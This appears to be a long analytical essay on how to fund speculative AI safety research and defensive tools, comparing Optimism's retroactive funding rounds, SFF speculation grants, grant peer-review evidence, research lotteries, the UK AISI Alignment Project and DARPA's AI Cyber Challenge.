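Round 3 had 1,594 applicants. Voters spent over a week reviewing complaints and removed 967 applicants, many of them spam, according to Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024). After corrections, 643 remained. The median voter spent 16 hours on the whole round, so a voter who tried to read everything in that time would have had about 90 seconds per project.

Voters could choose which projects to assess, and some picked those they already knew and liked. A project needed votes from at least 17 people to receive anything, so little-known projects risked getting nothing, and applicants began canvassing voters. In a small, unrepresentative poll, voters reported receiving more than 15 private messages each, and several complained that the round had become a popularity contest.

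Optimism had hoped voters would share the work by publishing lists of recommended amounts for others to copy. But anyone with a vote could publish a list, whether or not they knew the subject. Most of the 20 most-used lists gave no clear reasons for their figures, and a few voters used lists to promote their own projects.

Voters also had to compare things that have little in common, such as a programming library and a series of educational events. Under Optimism's guiding rule, "impact = profit", a project that had done $100,000 of good and earned $70,000 from it should receive the missing $30,000, but voters couldn't work out either number. The round 3 form covered grants and donations but not venture capital, and one project reported the money it had received without mentioning tokens Optimism had already promised it.

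Even judging projects only on their past results proved difficult. Optimism's *RetroPGF2* (2023) found that applicants in round 2 tended to describe their hopes instead of their results, and voters argued over whether expected future benefits should count. Counting them means voters have to guess what will be useful, which retroactive funding was supposed to avoid.

### Why the best projects earned so little extra

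In round 3 of Optimism's retroactive funding, a recipient in the top 1% got about 300,000 OP, six or seven times the median. Investors in long shots need a much wider spread of rewards. In the earlier example, the research project needed a reward 21 times as large as the defensive tool's. If judges paid as evenly as Optimism's did, almost nobody would be willing to finance the research project.

The voting rule contributed to this. Each project's reward depended on the median of its votes, which limits the influence of a small group of colluding voters but also that of a small group of enthusiasts. Suppose 21 people vote on a project. Eleven give it 2% of the budget and ten give it 15%. The average is 8.2%, but the median is 2%, the same as if all 21 had voted for 2%. Under the S-process, a single enthusiast with a budget can get a project funded.

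A flat distribution also favours applicants who divide their work. Carl Cervone, a co-founder of the data company Open Source Observer, explained why in the discussion of *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*. From memory, he said that many voters gave 1–2% to almost anything useful and were wary of giving more than 10% to anything. A small project might therefore get 1–2% and a large one 3–5%. If the large project applied as five small ones, it could expect 5–10% in total.

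In Round 3, the top recipient was Protocol Guild, which shares money among Ethereum's core developers. It received 660,000 OP and had over 100 full-time contributors, so each one's share was about 6,000 OP. The 112 people who applied as individuals received an average of 15,000 OP. This difference gives developers a reason to apply separately, though some of the individual applicants may have deserved more than a typical guild member.

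### Who deserves the credit?

Round 2 tried to pay individual contributors to larger projects. The Optimism Foundation nominated lists of people and set each person's share of whatever the voters awarded. The most controversial list covered EIP-4844, an upgrade to Ethereum that made networks like Optimism cheaper to run. OP Labs, which develops Optimism's software, had worked closely on the upgrade, but the list still left out people who belonged on it.

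Some Ethereum developers objected to the incentive as well as the omissions. One wondered whether he should choose tasks that Optimism was likely to reward. Another expected people to favour visible and popular work. Protocol Guild avoids these arguments by letting core developers run their own list, but its shares don't depend on the quality of each person's work, so it can't pay extra for an unusually good contribution.

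### Replacing opinions with formulas

In 2024 Optimism tested measurements and expertise separately. In round 4, voters chose how much weight to give various measures of activity instead of judging the apps, and a formula calculated the payments. Voters found this much easier, and they generally thought the top apps got what they deserved. But the formula didn't capture quality or momentum, and it did badly with new kinds of software whose usefulness didn't yet show in the data.

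In Round 5, voters went back to judging projects, and each was assigned 20 to 30 in one category. Optimism added 27 guest voters, selected by an algorithm using data from the code-sharing site GitHub. Experts and non-experts made clearly different choices. After seeing both sets of results, about 80% of the voters who answered a survey preferred the experts'. But the rewards were still spread quite evenly, and voters again felt that the best projects had received too little.

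Open Source Observer argued after round 6 that relying on experts leads to gatekeeping, and that only better measurement would solve this. The company supplies much of Optimism's data, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But gatekeeping is a risk in a field with few experts, since they are often the applicants' colleagues or rivals. Optimism noticed the same problem in round 3, when people who knew a subject well usually worked on one or more of the projects in it.

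For Season 7, voters chose between formulas. A simple one has the form

score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … ,

where each m is a measurement, such as the number of transactions an app handles, and each w is the weight it gets. Optimism measured projects and paid them monthly, instead of holding one large vote a year.

Formulas can also credit software that users never see, an advantage over quadratic funding, which tends to miss it. For the developer tools, Open Source Observer used records of which programs depend on which others. The 151 applicants were responsible for 3,305 published software packages, far more than voters could have examined by hand.

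An app that earns rewards for transactions can send tokens back and forth between its own accounts. Optimism's *Retro Funding 2025* predicted this kind of manipulation, citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. Optimism responded by changing how it measured projects, revising the formulas repeatedly during Season 7. The published evidence doesn't show how much cheating there was. GFX Labs, a company active in Optimism's governance, complained in 2025 of "years of playing whack-a-mole" with projects that exploited the programme, but gave no figures.

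Frequent changes also keep developers and investors from planning around the rewards, because they can't predict next year's formula. In 2024 the makers of Wagmi and Viem, two popular developer tools, said they couldn't rely on the rewards because rounds were too rare and the amounts too unpredictable. Monthly payments solve the problem of rare rounds, but repeatedly changing the formula to stay ahead of cheats makes the amounts even less predictable.

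Buterin's "deep funding" tries to extend a few expert judgements to many projects. People submit AI models that estimate how much of the credit for each open-source program belongs to the software it depends on, and human jurors answer the same question for a small sample. The models whose answers best match the jurors' determine the payments. In Gitcoin's October 2025 version, jurors made roughly 500 evaluations across 98 projects. If each evaluation compared two projects, the jurors covered about a tenth of the 4,753 possible pairs.

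This saves a lot of reading, but agreement with the jurors doesn't prove that the payments were right. If jurors favour famous projects, a model that does the same will score well. Someone would have to check the payments against evidence that neither the jurors nor the models had seen, such as how much harm resulted when a library stopped working.

### Did the rewards change what people built?

Optimism found that many round 2 recipients were surprised by their awards, so the prospect of payment probably hadn't motivated their work. Two years and four rounds later, *Retro Funding 2025* acknowledged there was still too little evidence that the rewards had caused significant growth.

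The most detailed attempt to answer this question covers the Season 7 rewards for apps. In *Part 2* of a review published in summer 2025, Cervone reports that deposits in the apps that applied rose by about $800 million, or 21%, between January and June 2025. But two large apps, Uniswap and Morpho, brought in over $1 billion between them. Without them, deposits in the funded apps fell by $235 million. The funded apps' share of all deposits on Optimism's family of networks grew from 84% to 93%, so some of their gains probably came from unfunded apps on those networks.

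Cervone also compares the rewards with Optimism's income. In the first half of 2025, Optimism earned 3,177 ether and paid app developers tokens worth 2,713 ether, or 1.17 ether of income for each ether paid out. The ratio for round 4 was 0.56. It rose even though income fell slightly, because in Season 7 Optimism paid out fewer tokens and each one was worth less. At round 4's exchange rate, the Season 7 tokens would have been worth about 3,840 ether and the ratio would have been 0.83. Optimism would also have earned much of the income without paying any rewards.

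Cervone acknowledges these limits and says the review doesn't establish cause and effect. To establish it, he sensibly suggests funding a random half of the projects close to the qualifying line and following both the funded and unfunded projects.

His interviews with dozens of developers may be more informative than the totals. Mature apps such as Velodrome and Morpho didn't change their plans for the rewards. Younger teams said the money was decisive, because they used it to hire people, pay for computing and keep going for longer. The rewards were useful to those teams as grants for the next month's work, but a team had to survive long enough to collect the first payment.

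### How the programme stopped

In July 2025, *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8*, from Optimism's Budget Board, first suggested spending 87 million OP (then worth about $47 million) over the next year. GFX Labs replied that Retro Funding hadn't consistently shown good value and that supporters should explain why it was better than destroying the tokens. Within weeks the board cut its request to 5 million OP for Season 8, compared with a budget of 16 million for Season 7. Optimism's *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings* attributes the cut to the programme's unclear return.

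Even the smaller programme didn't go ahead. The Optimism Foundation's *S8 Retro Funding Mission* (2025) records that voters let through up to 1.35 million OP for apps on 30 July. But Optimism paused retroactive funding after Season 7 and started no new rounds, according to its *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026), which forecasts no payments before May 2027. By August 2026 Optimism had committed 81.4 million OP in all, less than a tenth of the reserve.

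Optimism says it wants to evaluate its past spending and make sure that any future rewards fit its strategy, which now centres on winning corporate customers, so the pause is only partly a judgment on retroactive funding. It also clearly illustrates the risk that worries investors. Optimism had reserved 859 million OP for a stated purpose and published its principles, but developers still couldn't count on another payment once its priorities changed.

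Impact certificates are meant to attract investors who would carry this risk, but trials have involved far less money. In 2023 Manifund and Astral Codex Ten ran one for forecasting projects, with $20,000 promised for buying certificates in the successful ones, a tenth of what the theorist needs. Forecasting projects are also easier to judge than AI safety theory, because many produce something people can use within months.

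### Rewarding grantmakers for good guesses

AI safety funding already has a retroactive element, but it rewards the people who choose the projects. SFF's speculators make early grants from personal budgets, which later grow or shrink depending on how the S-process recommenders judge those grants. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* says the scheme began in 2022 with about 20 speculators and $4 million. By February 2025 there were about 40 speculators, with $20 million between them.

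A speculation grant is an advance on any later award. If a project receives $Y early and the full round recommends $Z, SFF pays a further $Z − $Y, or nothing if Y is larger. The project never has to give money back. These examples come from the 2025 results published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund:

| Recipient | Speculation grant | Round's recommendation | Still to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA, a DNA-screening project | $80,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,420,000 |
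| David Lorell | $130,000 | $230,000 | $100,000 |
| John Wentworth | $200,000 | $258,000 | $58,000 |
| James Payor | $210,000 | $202,000 | $0 |
| Secure AI Project | $520,000 | $383,000 | $0 |

Speculators had already paid out $6.15 million of the $34.33 million recommended that year. For the three individual researchers in the table, speculators had approved more than half of the money before the recommenders decided.

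SFF adjusts the speculators' budgets through "impact futures". In SFF's example, Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant to the Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000. At the next round, the recommenders' curves determine how much that grant was worth. The software values the best dollar in the round at $1 and everything else relative to it. On this scale, Alice's $50,000 grant is worth $33,000.

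Jaan Tallinn, who funds the scheme, then decides the total to add back to the speculators' budgets, and SFF divides it in proportion to the value of their grants. If the total is three times the combined value of those grants, Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her new budget is $249,000. With that multiplier, a grant pays for itself if the recommenders consider it, per dollar, at least a third as valuable as the best dollar in the round. A grant they consider worthless costs Alice the full $50,000 of her budget.

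Alice can't keep any of this money. Her budget is an entry in SFF's spreadsheet, and she stands to gain or lose influence and reputation. An investor in an impact certificate could lose their savings, so speculators like Alice can take more risks. They also don't need a profit to make up for years of waiting, the requirement that made distant rewards so expensive in the investor's calculation.

However, impact futures settle within months, long before most research produces anything. The recommenders mostly see the same proposal that Alice saw, perhaps with a little more progress and after some discussion. If she backs the theorist and the recommenders are unimpressed, her budget shrinks, and the standard procedure doesn't restore it even if the theorist publishes a brilliant proof five years later. The scheme therefore rewards her for predicting the recommenders' opinions. SFF recognises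 this and says speculators may also use their budgets for projects the recommenders are unlikely to value, but anyone who does so often will run out of money.

Five of the nine publicly named recommenders in 2025 were also on SFF's public list of speculators. SFF removes a speculator's own curves when it values their grants, so they can't rate their own grants. But they can still argue for those grants in meetings, and their colleagues may share their tastes.

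*Lightcone Commons* calls the people who make the platform's immediate grants "direct grantors". A later award to the same project only refills their budgets, dollar for dollar. But the platform encourages funders to give more to grantors whose choices later look excellent, and to repay part of a grant that narrowly missed the next round's cut. A funder who values unusual ideas could use partial repayment to protect a grantor who backed the theorist. Funders can also require a check before each grant goes out, which would help with projects that might do harm.

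Oliver Habryka planned only a limited number of direct grants for the first round. In later rounds, he wants most of the successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying.

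## Which designs suit speculative safety research?

Most projects like the theorist's will fail, so a funder who gives up after one bad round is probably giving up too early. The funder also has to find one of the few people who can judge the work, and then wait years to learn whether that person was right. A successful theory of how AI systems generalise could help companies make their models safer, but it could also help them build more capable models that nobody knows how to control.

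Much of the best evidence on funding uncertain research comes from medicine and energy, where economists and psychologists have studied thousands of scored proposals.

### How much can reviewers tell from a proposal?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) relies on panels of scientists to decide which medical research to fund. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated this process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement between reviewers about the quality of the same application.

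Discussion led grant reviewers on the same panel to largely agree, but different panels reached different views. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.08 among reviewers working alone. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels.

A much larger study found more agreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, where 1 would mean that differences in scores came entirely from differences between applications. Earlier studies they cite put the reliability of a single reviewer between 0.17 and 0.37. Averaging several reviewers improves on this. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has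 reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If reviewers' scores correlate at r = 0.3, it takes seven reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability. There may not be seven people competent to review the theorist's draft. Recruiting specialists may not improve agreement, since the Norwegian reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members did.

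Averaging also can't correct a mistake that most reviewers share. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) looked for such mistakes in a real grant competition at an American medical school, in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 researchers, and hid the names of applicants and reviewers. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel proposals scored lower. Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misunderstood ideas from outside the established way of thinking, though they can't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average.

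Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own field, probably because they could see more flaws. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. This could hurt the theorist badly if a specialist reviews the theory and generalists review the other proposals. The theory may then look weaker only because its reviewer understood it better.

The same caution seems to affect scientists who already have grants. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025), Azoulay and Greenblatt examined more than 100,000 cycles of the standard NIH grant between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how far scientists had moved from their previous work. By every measure, the NIH renewed riskier grants markedly less often, and the difference was larger for new investigators.

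### Letting one person overrule the others

ARPA-E, the US government's agency for ambitious energy technology, collects outside reviews but lets a program director overrule them. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) studied 1,216 proposals from the agency's first years, each with about three reviews. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% had average scores too low to have been funded if the agency had picked only the highest-scoring proposals.

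The directors seemed to favour proposals that at least one reviewer strongly supported. Among proposals with the same lowest score, each extra point on the highest score (out of five) was associated with a 16-percentage-point higher chance of selection. The lowest score made no clear difference among proposals with the same highest score. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative" over others with the same average score.

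Overruling the reviewers didn't clearly make results worse. Three-quarters of the finished projects had produced a publication, a patent application or some sign of commercial progress. The low-scoring projects were four percentage points more likely to have done so, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the directors' choices may have lowered the chance of such results by as much as ten points or not at all. Goldstein and Kearney also couldn't see what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have achieved, and a few years is too short to judge energy technology.

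Some funders give this power to reviewers instead of staff. The Villum Foundation in Denmark asks three members of a 21-person panel to rate each anonymous application to its Villum Experiment programme. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), each reviewer can also cast one decisive vote, often called a golden ticket, and the foundation tries to fund every application that receives one.

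Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the reasoning behind it on 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference had rejected. The table compares four rules with a random draw for choosing which of these papers to accept if the conference had taken 10% more each year, judged by how much other researchers went on to cite the papers chosen. The gains are in percentile points, so a gain of 5 might mean moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile for citations.

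| Rule for choosing the extra papers | Gain over a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One reviewer far above the rest | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

A lone supporter was no better a guide than chance. Wang also compared pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one of the two had a reviewer who thought it good enough to accept. The papers with such a reviewer did only 0.2 points better.

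This counts against golden tickets more than against the S-process, where the other recommenders may also like a champion's favourite. That makes the S-process more like ranking by the highest single score, which did almost as well as ranking by the average.

Wang's results also concern finished papers and typical citation counts. A funder who makes risky bets cares mostly about rare, enormous successes, and Wang says the data don't settle how well lone supporters find those. Citations are also a poor measure of safety, because a paper that makes models more capable may be cited often. Villum's programme could provide a better test, but the published research on it relies on interviews and surveys.

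### Giving researchers time to fail

In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and unanimously opposed the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi got the grant and put nearly all his effort into the third project anyway. Within four years he had strong evidence that it could work, and it won him a share of the 2007 Nobel prize. He needed money he could redirect, since no reviewer would have used a golden ticket on the project.

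*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares standard NIH grants with support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). A typical NIH grant pays for a defined project for three to five years. HHMI appoints a scientist for five years, usually renews the appointment at least once, and lets the scientist change direction. The first review is lenient, and scientists who lose their appointment still get two years of money to wind down or find another funder.

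Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI's scientists with NIH-funded ones who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. HHMI's scientists published 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. One would expect both more successes and more failures if they were taking bigger risks.

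HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, however. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for measurable differences, but HHMI might have spotted promise that the prize committees missed. HHMI also offers prestige, extra resources and detailed feedback, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from patience.

The obvious change for the theorist would be a longer grant. At $100,000 a year, $5 million could support 25 theorists for two years or ten for five years. Both options fund 50 years of work, but longer grants depend on fewer people, so each bad choice wastes more money. They suit a funder who is better at judging people than proposals. Shorter grants are better for a funder who can't judge either and wants to try as many ideas as possible.

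The theory behind the HHMI comparison also suggests a way to combine grants with retroactive rewards. In Manso's model, the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. The funder should promise to keep paying after a poor start, even if stopping looks sensible by then. A five-year grant followed by a prize for an important result would do both. With the grant, the theorist wouldn't need an investor, and the prize wouldn't have to cover the cost of everyone else's failures.

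### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't reliably rank the better proposals, a funder might as well choose among them at random. Wang cites a study of 6,873 American heart and lung grants in which panel rankings were barely better than chance at predicting which would lead to a highly cited paper. All of those grants had won funding, so the study suggests that panels struggle to tell good proposals from very good ones, but it doesn't show that they can't recognise bad ones.

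Austria's main science funder has used a lottery for its 1000 Ideas programme since 2019. The funder's scientific board first removes implausible or unadventurous proposals without knowing who wrote them. An international jury then decides which of the rest are good enough, and the final choice among those is partly random. Grants run from €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years, close to what the theorist wants.

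*Funding high-risk research*, by Vingre, describes an evaluation that compared the programme with the funder's ordinary grants. Under the programme, an applicant's past citations mattered less to the outcome, and signs of novel or interdisciplinary work mattered more. Citation results also varied more. About a quarter of the winners said their projects had missed their original aims, though some of these projects produced new methods or collaborations. Vingre's employer, Technopolis, carried out the evaluation with the funder, so an independent check would be useful.

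Lotteries may also attract more applicants. The British Academy awards small research grants by lottery among the applications its fellows consider good enough. Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* reports that applications per round rose from about 600 to over 1,100 after the change, and that around 60% pass the quality test. If a simpler system attracts nearly twice as many applications, it may not save reviewers much time.

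A German funder avoided this problem by holding the lottery first and reviewing only the winners. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* estimates that this cut the total cost of the process by 68%, and the number of funded projects led by women rose by 23%. However, an excellent proposal can lose before anyone has read it. That can already happen at funders with too few staff, where hurried officers tend to pick what they know. A lottery would at least give an unfamiliar theorist the same chance as everyone else.

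### A panel for alignment research

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran a large panel competition for this kind of research called the Alignment Project. It launched in July 2025 and received over 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. As with SFF, most rejections came early. About one applicant in 13 was funded, but nearly 60% of those shortlisted were.

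AISI judged the first submissions on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. It then helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The innovation criterion should help the theorist, but feasibility and actionability probably wouldn't, because nobody knows whether the mathematics will work or what a company could do with it. The theorist's chances would depend heavily on how AISI weighed these criteria.

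The results suggest that a panel can fund theory if it sets out to. AISI grouped its published research questions by academic discipline, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and invited ideas that weren't on the list. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and information shape an AI system's behaviour, and Stanford researchers working on a more predictable way to train models. But these are eminent professors, and an unknown theorist with no institution might have found it harder to convince the panel about the team.

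The grant sizes were suitable too, typically ranging from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The programme has been weaker on continuity. When AISI announced the winners, it said the next round would open in the summer, but its *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A theorist who narrowly missed the first round and spent months improving the proposal may have nowhere to send it.

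Companies that build advanced AI also help pay for the project. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the £27 million total, and Anthropic and Microsoft are among the other backers. These companies bring expertise as well as money, but they could profit from findings that make models more capable, so they may not be the best judges of which results are too dangerous to publish.

### How well does this evidence apply to AI safety?

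The findings about reviewers probably apply best to speculative safety research. If medical scientists with decades of shared standards can't agree on a proposal, people in a young field who disagree about what the problem is are unlikely to do better. Safety reviewers probably penalize novelty too, although a funder that openly looks for strange ideas may do so less than the NIH.

ARPA-E is a weaker guide. Its directors set technical targets, such as a battery system that costs at most $250 per kilowatt-hour, and reviewers could disagree about whether a team would reach them. In AI safety, experts disagree about what the targets should be. A director may also never find out whether a hunch about a theory of agency was right, as they eventually would with a hunch about a battery. ARIA, a British agency that also relies on programme directors, may eventually provide more direct evidence, because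 its Safeguarded AI programme funds teams working on formal verification and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics (ARIA's *Funded projects*).

HHMI's scientists had already proved themselves, so five years of freedom may help people like them much more than it would help a 24-year-old with one blog post. None of these studies covered research that might be dangerous if it succeeded.

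### What officers, recommenders and small donors can offer

Program officers can do most of what speculative research needs. They can seek out theorists who haven't applied, stay in touch with them for years and adjust projects as they progress. ARPA-E's directors also deliberately funded different approaches to the same goal, which outside reviewers couldn't do because each saw only a few proposals. A Coefficient Giving officer could back three incompatible theories, expecting at least two to be wrong.

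Program officers may need to change how they renew grants for speculative work. At the end of a grant, Coefficient Giving's officers look mainly at what the money has achieved. HHMI's scientists believe that their first review depends more on whether they have started uncertain new projects than on what they have achieved. That is a fairer test for a theorist two years into a hard problem.

Shared blind spots are harder to fix. ARPA-E hires its directors for three-year terms, which brings in new tastes and removes the temptation to build a career on safe choices. But directors often leave before the results arrive. A funder could keep its permanent officers and give a few visiting researchers their own budgets, so that somebody with different tastes is always spending money.

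The S-process already has this variety. SFF's 2025 tracks spent their money very differently, and the theorist needs only one supporter among them. But one person's enthusiasm is a noisy signal. Suppose 12 recommenders independently score a project of average quality, each with a reliability of 0.3. The most enthusiastic recommender will, on average, place it in the top 9% of projects. A recommender with nine minutes per application can do little to correct that impression.

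Turn-taking does remove the noise that comes from some people scoring more harshly than others. The NIH reviewers were each consistent but differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. But in the Norwegian data, stable differences between reviewers explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of it came from particular applications and from effects the study couldn't explain, which turn-taking doesn't reduce. Turn-taking also doesn't help if a specialist is harsh only on projects in their own field.

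A sensible recommender would therefore treat early excitement as a reason to read further. In the theorist's case, the recommender might ask an outside specialist to spend two days on the draft, which at $1,000 a day would cost 1% of the $200,000 request. Speculation grants help because a small early payment gives the theorist time to produce something the specialist can check.

Quadratic funding is less suited to speculative safety research. Boudreau and colleagues found signs that the rankings of the closest experts were more meaningful than the averages of larger, less informed groups, especially among the best proposals. Adding more small donors enlarges the less informed group. Small donors could still help fund things that researchers use themselves, such as a seminar series or a shared software library, because the users know whether these are any good.

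The designs also differ in how they handle results that might be dangerous to publish. An officer can agree with the theorist beforehand on who will see a worrying result, and pay the same amount whether or not it stays secret. A crowdfunding campaign needs a public pitch. Retroactive rewards are even less suited to secret work, because a researcher who hides a finding from the judges can't collect. A funder could appoint a few judges who promise confidentiality, but investors would then have to trust rewards for work they can't inspect.

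### Agent foundations, judged at two dates

The outcome of retroactive funding depends on when judges evaluate the work, as the history of agent foundations illustrates. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions, including about itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did much of the early work, funded largely by gifts from individuals such as Jaan Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel.

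In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked outside academics and its own advisers to review MIRI's papers. In its published account, it compared the output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It had strong reservations about the research but gave MIRI $500,000. The month that account appeared, MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A highly regarded machine-learning researcher gave it a very positive review. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.75 million over three years, partly because of that review.

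A retroactive judge at the end of 2017 would probably have paid well for logical induction, at least if they trusted the same reviewer. Earlier papers in the same line of research might have earned almost nothing. An investor who had backed the whole programme would have depended on one late result and one favourable expert.

By January 2024, MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. A judge who asked at that point whether agent foundations had made any AI system safer would have found little to reward, but one who asked whether logical induction was correct and original could have given the same answer as in 2017. An investor who put up $500,000 in mid-2016 and wanted a 15% annual return would have needed about $1.4 million by then, before allowing for the risk of failure.

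Neither verdict has to be final. John Wentworth and David Lorell work on related questions, and in 2025 SFF recommended money for both. If their work succeeds in 2030, the 2024 judge will seem to have decided too soon. Open Philanthropy could make a modest grant despite its doubts, then give more after a surprising result. Staged grants from a patient program officer are meant to allow roughly this.

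### What if research gets much faster?

Much of the case against retroactive rewards for research depends on the long wait, and AI may be shortening it. AI systems can now prove hard theorems and run long series of experiments with little help. A theory of how models generalise should also make predictions about the next model, and companies release new models every few months. A theorist might learn within a year what would once have taken five years to learn.

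Getting an answer after one year instead of five would reduce the reward needed for the $100,000 research project in the earlier calculation from $4.0 million to $2.3 million. Investors would also need a smaller advantage over the funder. To match grants that succeed 5% of the time, 5.5% of their projects would have to succeed, instead of 7.9%.

Cheaper research would help even more. Suppose AI does most of the research, so that an attempt costs $10,000 and takes a year. A reward of $230,000 would then be enough, well below the $500,000 that Scott Alexander imagined for an important insight. Many researchers could pay for such an attempt themselves, without an investor. Retroactive prizes may already be a good idea for small, quick questions with a clear answer.

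Funders might not have to wait for the real outcome either. Someone Chen consulted in the autumn of 2026 wrote that "AIs are now superhuman at forecasting". If so, a funder could ask AI forecasters how highly experts will value a new theorem in five years and pay part of the reward at once. Such forecasts are hard to check. A forecaster can build a track record on elections or share prices, but few questions about the value of alignment theory have ever had a clear answer.

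Faster research also helps the other designs. An officer who can see results in three months can start with a small grant and increase it quickly, without paying investors for their risk. S-process recommenders who meet every quarter could see how the last round's choices turned out before making the next ones. Retroactive rewards would still be the better design only where investors or researchers know something the officers don't.

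AI shortens some parts of the wait more than others. It can check the theorist's proof in a day, but finding out whether the theorem describes real systems takes experiments, and finding out whether it prevented any harm may take much longer. Experts easily followed the proofs behind logical induction but still disagree about its value.

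## Which designs suit defensive tools that can be deployed?

Outsiders can often test a defensive tool within months, so the long wait that makes retroactive rewards expensive for theoretical research is less of a problem. But a tool needs money at three stages, and a type of payment that suits one stage may not work at another.

| Stage | What the team needs | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
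| Building a first version | Salaries, even if the idea fails | The team and its plan |
| Proving that it works | Realistic tests and time to fix mistakes | How it performs on those tests |
| Maintaining it for years | Steady salaries | Whether it still works and who uses it |

A tool that doesn't exist yet has no users to donate and no results to reward, so somebody has to pay the developers based on their plan. AI is making this stage cheaper. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the smallest teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for software that repairs other software, had AI write over 90% of its code and finished fourth of seven finalists. A team that can build this cheaply may be able to wait for a retroactive reward.

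Once a version of the tool exists, a funder can test it on problems with known answers and pay according to its score. The wait for payment is short and the odds of earning it are fairly good, so the tool in the earlier example needed a reward of only about $192,000 for $100,000 of work. Users can also donate, because they know from experience whether the tool is worth keeping.

Rewards are less useful for routine upkeep. Suppose an investor pays the $206,000 needed to keep one developer working on Commec for a year, and a funder promises a reward if the tool still works at the end. With a 95% chance of success and a required return of 15%, the reward must be about $249,000. The funder gets little for the extra $43,000, because the developer was already likely to succeed. A yearly grant, renewed only if the tool keeps passing its tests, would be cheaper.

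### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. It wanted AI systems that could find security flaws in open-source software and fix them without human help. DARPA's *AIxCC* gives the total prize money as $29.5 million, but only 29% of that depended on the final:

| Date | What DARPA paid for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Written plans from seven small businesses | $7 million |
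| August 2024 | Reaching the final, $2 million for each of seven teams | $14 million |
| August 2025 | First, second and third place | $8.5 million |

DARPA (2024) gave seven small businesses $1 million each before they had shown a working system. Government experts had scored each company's plan on its feasibility, technical approach and strategy for open-source release, and these seven scored highest. Four of them reached the final, compared with three of the other 35 entrants. The judges may have picked stronger teams, so this doesn't show that the money caused the difference. Team Atlanta, which won, and Theori, which came third, were not among the seven.

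For the final, the organisers copied real open-source projects and planted flaws in them, mostly modelled on past flaws. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models, and its system ran unaided for about 143 hours. A working fix earned up to six points, while proof that a flaw existed earned at most two because it saves a developer less work. Slow answers lost up to half their points, and teams with many wrong answers lost part of their total.

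DARPA (2024) published the semifinal results, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) has those of the final:

| | Semifinal | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws fixed | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task, but it counts any successful submission as a task, including a proof that a flaw exists without a fix, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. That is about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team fixed, excluding the prizes and the years of development.

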